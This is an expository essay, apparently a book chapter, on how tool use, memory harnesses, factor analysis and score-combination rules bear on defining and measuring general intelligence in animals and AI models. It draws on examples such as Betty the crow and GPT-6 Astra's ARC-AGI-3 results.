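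The definition of tool use doesn't mention intelligence, and some insects satisfy it. Certain female digger wasps lay an egg in a burrow, fill the entrance with soil, and pound the soil down with a pebble held in their jaws. They do this without being taught, as part of a fixed routine for closing burrows. Using a tool is therefore not enough to make an animal intelligent.

Tool use by New Caledonian crows is harder to dismiss as evidence of intelligence. In 2002, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put a small bucket of food in an upright tube and gave two captive crows a straight wire and a hooked one. Abel, the male, carried off the hooked wire, and Betty, the female, then bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket. The researchers repeated the test with only straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and Abel got it once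 with the wire still straight.

Other experiments tested whether crows can plan with tools. Alex Taylor and colleagues (2007) gave seven crows a stick too short to reach some meat but long enough to fetch a longer stick. Six of the seven first used the short stick to try to get the long one, and four got the meat on the first trial. Auguste von Bayern and colleagues (2018) gave eight crows Sultan's problem, with food they could reach only by joining short pieces together. Four succeeded, and one went on to make tools from three and four pieces.

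Some of this is probably inherited. Hand-reared crows start to use sticks without ever seeing it done, and wild-caught crows often bend plant stems when they make hooks, so Betty may have been applying an old habit to a new material. She still had to adapt the habit to a problem that no crow meets in the forest, and solving that problem is better evidence of intelligence than using a tool.

### Operating, choosing and making

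The wasp and the crows show that tool use includes at least three abilities. The wasp can *operate* a tool. The crows that fetched the long stick also *chose* one, since they had to see which stick would do which job, and Betty *made* one. People can also have one of these abilities without another. For example, a surgeon may be able to choose the right instrument after an injury has left her hands too weak to hold it.

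General intelligence probably doesn't require operating tools, but there is a much stronger case that it requires the ability to see what would serve a purpose. Creatures without limbs that lived in the open sea, talked to each other, and did mathematics in their heads would be generally intelligent even if they had never operated a tool. But if one of them grew arms and still couldn't see that a long stick reaches further than a short one, we would doubt its intelligence.

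That claim depends on how broadly one defines a tool. Google DeepMind's definition covers any helpful outside resource, so the sea creatures would be using a tool whenever one asked another to remember a number. Tool use would then be hard to avoid, but only because the term would include almost any outside help.

### How a language model calls a tool

A language model has no hands, and it can only produce text. Its harness, the software around it, turns some of that text into actions. An invented example with two tools shows the steps:

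1. Before the conversation starts, the harness adds a description of each tool to the text that the model reads. One tool, `exchange_rate`, needs the names of two currencies. The other, `calculator`, needs a sum.
2. A user asks how many yen €1,250 would buy today.
3. The model predicts text as usual, but what it writes is a request, `exchange_rate(EUR, JPY)`. Then it stops.
4. The harness recognises the request, looks up the rate and adds the result, 171.4, to the text.
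5. The model reads the longer text and writes a second request, `calculator(1250 * 171.4)`. The harness adds 214250.
6. The model writes an ordinary sentence telling the user that €1,250 would buy 214,250 yen.

Here, the harness does almost everything needed to operate the tools, and the model only has to write each request in the right form. Choosing to use a tool is harder, because the model must recognise that its training can't have included today's exchange rate. Otherwise, it might hallucinate a plausible rate.

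In early systems, people usually decided when a model should use a tool. In *Toolformer* (2023), Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta tried to have a model learn this for itself. They started with ordinary text, such as a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The model suggested places to insert tool requests, such as a calculator request for 400 ÷ 1,400 just before "29%", and the software ran them. A request stayed in the text only if its result made the next words easier to predict. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the remaining requests included.

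Toolformer solved 40.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems with its tools, which included a calculator, and 14.8% with them turned off. GPT-3, which was about 26 times larger and had no tools, solved 14.0%. Access to a calculator thus improved accuracy more than a large increase in size did, at least for arithmetic.

Current models can operate a whole computer, moving between websites, spreadsheets and email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI also improved the harness of its coding agent, Codex, when it released Astra. On another test, the new model and harness together finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as the old pair, but that figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model.

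### Otto's notebook

Perhaps tools that work this closely with a model are part of its mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for something like this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes there. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and goes there too.

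Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook, just as we would say Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened inside the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside. They don't extend this to every reference book. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote its contents down because he had accepted them.

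The main objection, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that being connected to a thinker is different from being part of one. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. Clark replies that a pencil, like a single brain cell, can be part of a larger system that thinks without thinking by itself. This answers the joke, but it doesn't explain how to tell which connected objects are parts of the thinker and which are only aids.

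Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind has limited bearing on a definition of intelligence. Even if it is, it gives him more beliefs, not a better ability to reason from them. But Clark and Chalmers's conditions do distinguish two kinds of AI tool. A file in which an agent records what it has worked out, and which it reads before every step, is a lot like Otto's notebook. A search engine is not, because it returns pages the agent has never seen and has no particular reason to trust. Clark and Chalmers thought that a person's access to the internet would usually fail their conditions.

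### What should a test allow?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that researchers should stop testing models without tools. He compares such testing to measuring a literate person's intelligence while "forbidding them to write anything down". He says the human brain has hardly evolved in the last 50,000 years, and that most of what makes human thought distinctive, such as writing, mathematics and institutions, came from accumulating tools during that time. He concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and the tools together.

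The history supports the claim that people *achieve* far more with tools, but it doesn't show that tools remove individual differences in intelligence. If two students sit the same exam with the same calculator and one does much better, the calculator can't explain the difference. Similarly, access to a library wouldn't bring a chimpanzee any closer to writing a history of France. Krakauer is right, though, that we learn little from a test without tools about how a system performs at work, where it has them.

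Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but mostly for practical reasons. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to what customers get. They add that the human brain has specialised modules too, and people don't test those separately to judge a person's intelligence.

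Burnell and colleagues admit that, awkwardly, this makes a model seem more intelligent whenever a new harness raises its score, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system searches the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the result measures how well it searches. They want researchers to consider each test separately, and at least to give the people in the comparison the same tools as the AI.

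Hendrycks and colleagues regard searching as a way to hide unreliable memory, and they make the same criticism of giving a model enormous amounts of text to read at once, though this looks less like using a tool. Developers now give models an entire program or a long record of earlier work to make up for their inability to store new memories. This is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They would accept a module that kept adjusting the model's own connections as it learned.

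The criticism of such workarounds is strongest when they fail. An agent that forgets what a customer told it a month ago has a real weakness, whatever the cause. But if the agent kept notes so well that nobody could tell it was using them, it would be odd to fail it for where it stores its memories, especially under a definition meant to measure abilities rather than designs.

A reasonable rule is to allow a tool unless it does the job the test is meant to measure. A calculator is fair in an economics exam but not in an arithmetic exam, and a search engine is fair in a test of planning a holiday but not in a test of memory. Test designers can't use this rule to decide whether memory or arithmetic belongs in the definition of intelligence, but once they have decided, they can use it to choose which tools to remove.

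### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, is the clearest case of a score that depends on the harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that in each game the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but is not told what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win.

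ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it set the human baseline. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games for the first time. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. The games are meant to test exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning.

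Scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both released in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17.

But GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). With the standard harness, it scored 70.3% (ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

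The adapter mainly supplies memory. It doesn't supply hints, a calculator or a program for solving games. With the standard harness, the model reasons about the game and chooses an action, and then the harness discards the reasoning. The model keeps only the notes it wrote for itself. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses *compaction*, which, according to The Decoder, means summarising the older parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off.

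OpenAI had asked for these changes in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings turned on. ARC Prize replied that it used the same basic setup for every company to keep the comparison fair, but by September it was publishing both kinds of score.

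ARC Prize's detailed results for GPT-6 Astra show how much memory matters. OpenAI lets users choose how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Amount of reasoning | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. With reasoning set to "none", there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's gain at that setting probably came from keeping a record of the game so far. On the games Astra solved with both setups, it also used about half as much text and finished more than three times as fast with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to keep working out the same things.

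### Which score describes the model?

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives one answer in its title. The harness did cause the gap between the two scores, but it didn't produce the 99.9% by itself. The same two settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July. From a starting point of 13.3% on the public games, that would be about 40%. If the settings alone explained the 99.9%, they would have helped the older model just as much.

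The human players' conditions are another reason to prefer the adapter. The players remembered their earlier moves and reasoning, but they had no scratch pad and couldn't run code. The adapter gives a model roughly the same advantages. The standard harness lets the model keep notes but discards its earlier reasoning, so it differs from the players' conditions in both respects. An equivalent human test would use a relay of strangers, each of whom read the notes left by the others and made one move. Nobody has published a score for such a relay, so there is no human figure to compare with 70.3%.

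A person can reason well and yet forget their earlier reasoning. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form new lasting memories. He would probably have struggled with a long ARC-AGI-3 game, but he still scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it contains everything a player needs and that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. That demand is fair if the definition of AGI includes deciding what is worth remembering. A system that can predict that it will lose its reasoning should write down whatever it will need, and GPT-6.2 Astra evidently doesn't always do this well enough. The standard score is also the only one that can still show progress, because GPT-6 Astra's score with the adapter was already close to the maximum.

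Under the rule about fair tools, the 100% score is the better measure of the four abilities ARC-AGI-3 was built to test, since memory isn't one of them. The 70.3% score also depends on skill at keeping notes. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both include memory in their definitions. Tests based on such definitions should measure memory separately, because a combined score can't show which ability failed.

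Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that requires a model to write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.35% without any change to the model. Part of the gain came from replaying low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result. But the harness also supplied a method for building a model of the game, and building such a model is one of the abilities under test. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the people who devised the method, much as Block credited his machine's puns to its programmers.

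Tool use is different when the model comes up with the method itself. ARC Prize also watched GPT-6 Astra play in a harness that let it run its own code. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It later added programs to handle combat, predict where moving patrols would go, and compare its predictions with what happened. Betty's hook is a simple example of the same thing, since she made it for a problem she had just encountered. Astra's tools are good evidence of intelligence because making them required understanding the game.

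Even modest models can do well with tools of this kind. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that used an open model and ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tried short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the standard harness. The two scores come from different sets of games, and Frieder credits many design choices together, so the result doesn't show that the open model is more intelligent. Model rankings are hard to interpret when the models have different tools for keeping notes.

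Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores also come from games with fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas people often give AI systems tasks with vague goals. Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what its user wanted. A better memory for its own reasoning would not necessarily help with that.

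## Are these separate capacities, and how should a definition combine them?

Testing memory separately from reasoning makes sense only if they are separate abilities, and the same is true of listing the four capacities separately. If two capacities on a list always rise and fall together, they may be one capacity under two names. Whether that matters depends on how a definition combines its capacities into an overall judgment.

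### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, explains many correlations with a few hidden quantities, called factors. Suppose a researcher gives hundreds of AI models three tests and finds these correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

- planning and causal reasoning, 0.72
- planning and fact-checking, 0.63
- causal reasoning and fact-checking, 0.56

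A single factor can account for all three correlations. Each test has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the factor. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for planning, 0.8 for causal reasoning and 0.7 for fact-checking fit them exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, which average 65%.

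One factor rarely fits the results of a larger set of tests, so researchers add others. If several tests of causal reasoning correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with the rest, they would need their own factor, which would be evidence that causal reasoning is a separate ability. Researchers have mostly used general benchmarks, though, so their results are only indirect evidence about the four capacities.

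### One factor or several?

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed how 29 LLMs performed on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so training that improves one ability can harm another.

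One of their tasks was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. It grouped with the reasoning tasks rather than with most of the knowledge tests. The researchers suggest that a model has to work out the right answer instead of relying on what it has stored. This is some evidence against Hendrycks and colleagues' treatment of truth discrimination as part of memory. But 29 models are very few for factor analysis, and the three factors fitted the data poorly.

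Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They expected to find four separate abilities beneath a general factor but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

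The higher correlations may be partly due to the design of the tests. All 12 used text, none tested spatial ability, and many had hundreds of questions, which reduces random error. But the average correlation was 0.63 even among the shorter tests.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, thinks such a general factor mostly reflects model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks and found one dominant factor with the usual method. When he used a method that takes size into account and lets scores level off near the top and bottom of the scale, he found three factors instead, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the variation that the tasks share.

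However, Kearns also tried a version that let scores level off but ignored size, and it gave almost the same split. So the factor broke up because he let scores level off, not because he allowed for size. When he removed the effect of size from each task separately, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of what the tasks have in common but leaves a lot unexplained. The only task that tested causal judgement grouped with recognising sarcasm and humour. That doesn't show that causal reasoning is the same ability as either, because identifying a factor takes several tests.

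Krakauer followed the general factor over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing, so his main analysis covers 19 models and five benchmarks. He used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, and found that the first component explained 90% of the variation, or 77% once he removed the steady improvement over time.

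He also compared seven models from the year to March 2024 with seven from the following six months. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, which he attributes to companies starting to specialise. With seven models in each group, one or two unusual models could have caused the drop. A later fall to 64% was measured on four benchmarks with only four models.

| | Models | Tests | Share of variation that the largest factor explains |
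|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 33% (82% for three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns, usual method | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (77% without the time trend) |
| People, for comparison | | | 40% to 50% |

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that what remained mostly correlated negatively, with correlations averaging −0.24. He concludes that models trade some skills for others, but the subtraction alone would produce almost the same average. The five benchmarks count nearly equally towards the component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. If the remaining scores vary equally on all five tests, their average correlation has to be −0.25.

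### Why models are not like a sample of people

Expensive cars tend to accelerate faster, brake harder and have better stereos. A factor analysis of car reviews would therefore find a general factor that roughly matches price, even though the stereo and the brakes work independently.

Among AI models, budget, size and release date could play the same role as price. Companies design each new model to beat the last one, train on overlapping collections of text, and often aim at the same benchmarks, as Krakauer points out. Kearns adds that they may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Children, by contrast, are not designed to outscore the previous year's children on every standard test. A common factor among models is therefore weak evidence that their abilities are a single ability.

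It also doesn't show that any model has balanced abilities. Take three invented models:

| | Mathematics | Reading a clock in a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 5 |
| Model B | 70 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 25 |

The correlation between the two tests is perfect, and yet all three models are far better at mathematics than at reading clocks.

This distinction helps in assessing a claim by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. If she means that a model's rank on one test doesn't predict its rank on another, the correlations above contradict her claim. Her claim is better supported if she means that we can't infer a model's other strengths from one of them, at least by reasoning as we would about a person.

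Her examples are of the second kind. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The small ones still count, so the total is 190. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse at problems they could otherwise solve. Those models are now old, but the image-reading errors on Humanity's First Exam show that the unevenness remains.

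### Capacities that come apart

A dissociation, in which a system has one ability but lacks another, is better evidence about whether the two are separate than a correlation is. One car with excellent brakes and no stereo is enough to show that braking and sound are separate, even if the two correlate closely across all cars. Henry Molaison showed that memory and reasoning are separate, because he could still reason after he lost the ability to form new lasting memories. The digger wasp shows that an animal can use a tool with little sign of understanding.

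Apes and crows are harder cases because they solve new problems with tools. A common test of whether animals understand the causes involved is the trap tube, a clear tube with food inside and a pit in its floor. An animal that moves the food the wrong way loses it in the pit. In 1994, Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli tested four capuchin monkeys, and only one learned to avoid the pit. When the researchers turned the tube over, so that the pit was on top and harmless, she went on avoiding it. She seemed to have learned which end to use without understanding why it worked. But an animal loses no food by avoiding a harmless pit, and human adults in a later study often avoided it too.

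A better test is whether the animal can solve a problem that looks different but works the same way. Gema Martin-Ordas, Josep Call and Fernando Colmenares (2008) found that great apes could solve both a trap tube and a table with a trap in it, but showed no sign of applying what they had learned on one to the other. In a study by Alex Taylor and colleagues (2009), three of six New Caledonian crows solved the tube, and all three then solved the table. But the same crows failed when the tube had a plain hole as well as a trap.

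In a 2007 review of earlier research, Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli concluded that animals do more than link events that occur together, but doubted that animals reason about causes they can't see, such as gravity. The crows are some evidence against such a sharp line between seen and unseen causes. The apes still suggest that an animal can be skilled with tools without fully understanding why they work.

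Other pairs of the four capacities can also occur one without the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90% of one set of causal questions correctly but almost never repaired a faulty system, and Stanovich's clever students could reason well and still choose badly. An agent can also know what causes what and still lack the instrumental rationality to choose well. But by Richens and Everitt's theorem, it can't keep choosing well under a wide range of interventions without causal knowledge.

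### Four ways to combine four scores

Suppose a system scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 out of 100 on four capacities. Its arithmetic mean is (90 + 90 + 90 + 10) ÷ 4 = 70. Its geometric mean, the fourth root of 90 × 90 × 90 × 10, is about 52. Its harmonic mean is 4 ÷ (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10) = 30, and its minimum is 10.

The table compares this system with one that scores 60 on everything. The last column shows the lowest score a system could get on the fourth capacity and still pass, if the pass mark is 50 and its other three scores are perfect.

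| Rule | 90, 90, 90, 10 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | Lowest fourth score that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 60 | 6.25 |
| Harmonic mean | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | 50 |

The uneven system scores higher under the arithmetic mean and lower under the other three rules. The last column shows how these rules relate to the difference between components and necessary conditions. Under the arithmetic mean, a system can pass without the fourth capacity. Under the minimum, it must reach the pass mark on every capacity, so every capacity is a necessary condition. Anyone who calls causal reasoning necessary has therefore chosen the minimum, or a rule close to it, even if they never write down a formula. If the thresholds differ between capacities, one can divide each score by its own threshold and check that the smallest result is at least 1.

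The geometric and harmonic means fall between the minimum and the arithmetic mean. A zero on any capacity makes the total zero, but strength elsewhere can make up for a low score above zero. These rules suit someone who thinks that a general intelligence needs at least a little of each capacity and that having more is better.

The rule for combining capacities also determines how much it matters whether they are separate. Overlap distorts a sum or average of scores, but does no harm if the definition treats each capacity as a necessary condition. For example, if the definition accidentally listed the weak capacity twice, the arithmetic mean would fall from 70 to 58, but the minimum would still be 10.

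### How three proposals combine them

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores from their ten domains. That fits badly with their own comparison of a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which suggests a total closer to the lowest domain score. The choice of rule greatly affects how close a system seems to AGI, but it doesn't change which systems qualify, because they require 100% and a system with full marks in every domain scores 100% under any of these rules.

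*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, puts the different means into a single formula:

Mₚ = ((c₁ᵖ + … + cₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. For scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10, this gives about 51.

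By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24, compared with Fourati's figure of 58 for the arithmetic mean, and GPT-4 scores 7 instead of 27. Both score much lower because they got zero on storing long-term memories. Fourati argues that a system with such a basic gap is less general than its average implies, which seems right.

The exact numbers mean less, because they depend on which tiny number Fourati puts in place of each zero to avoid multiplying by zero. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 corresponds to replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. Replacing them with 1% of full marks would have given about 39.

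Fourati also points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar visual puzzles. But a percentage on one test doesn't measure generality. If it did, GPT-6.2 Astra would be almost completely general, because it scored 95.8% on the same test, a result ARC Prize verified.

A more serious problem is that Fourati's measure would heavily penalize people who lack a single capacity. A deaf adult who scored zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else would get 90 on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but only about 38 on Fourati's. A strict rule gives sensible results only if every capacity on the list is necessary, so we have to decide whether they all are before choosing the rule.

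How a definition groups capacities also affects the result. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, an average that included a zero for adaptation. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within that domain, the score fell to 19%. A strict rule for combining domains can therefore miss a complete gap inside one of them, such as a lack of causal reasoning within problem solving in DeepMind's taxonomy.

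Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the median of their adult sample on even one of the ten faculties as a significant weakness, and they don't add the scores into a total. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each.

Most people wouldn't score above the median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If the scores followed bell curves and each pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is about what psychologists find between tests, the figure would be one in 11. Burnell and colleagues offer this standard as a way to describe systems, not as a pass mark. A definition of general intelligence that depends mostly on a system's weakest faculties therefore needs thresholds well below the median if most adults are to meet it.

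A definition that requires every capacity needs accurate tests, since one mistaken result is enough to fail a system. If each of ten tests has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a system that has all the capacities, that system has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

### How often must a system succeed?

So far, each capacity has had a single score, but Burnell and colleagues note that repeated attempts at the same task can produce wildly different results, especially when the task has many steps. If a model has a 70% chance of success on each attempt, then over five independent attempts it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 17% chance of succeeding every time. Any of these three figures could be reported as the model's score.

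Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to expose this difference. Its 544 questions are based on questions that some model had already got wrong. Requiring consistency cut the five best models' scores from 96–98% to an average of 86%. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

The drop could come from random slips or from specific weaknesses. A model with a 97% chance of success on every question would get five attempts in a row right on 86% of them (0.97⁵). Alternatively, a model with specific weaknesses might always succeed on 86% of the questions and be erratic on the rest. Random slips matter less for a definition, since a good speller who makes an occasional typing error can still spell. The many errors in reading images suggest that specific weaknesses explain at least part of the drop.

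Which score matters depends on the task. One success is enough for a mathematical proof, because a proof checker can reject the failed attempts, but a nurse has to get the dose right every time. Reliability also matters in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 100 steps without an error only about 5% of the time. If it noticed and corrected nine out of ten of its errors, it would finish with no uncorrected errors about 74% of the time. A system that is good at recognising its own mistakes can therefore be reliable even if it often makes them.

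A definition that takes people as its standard would naturally require as much consistency as adults show on the same questions, because requiring perfect consistency would exclude everyone.

Repeating a question is a limited test, because a system can be consistently right for a bad reason. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a neural network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The network was highly accurate, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers had often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions. Removing the ruler could have revealed this problem, whereas showing the network the same photograph repeatedly would not have.
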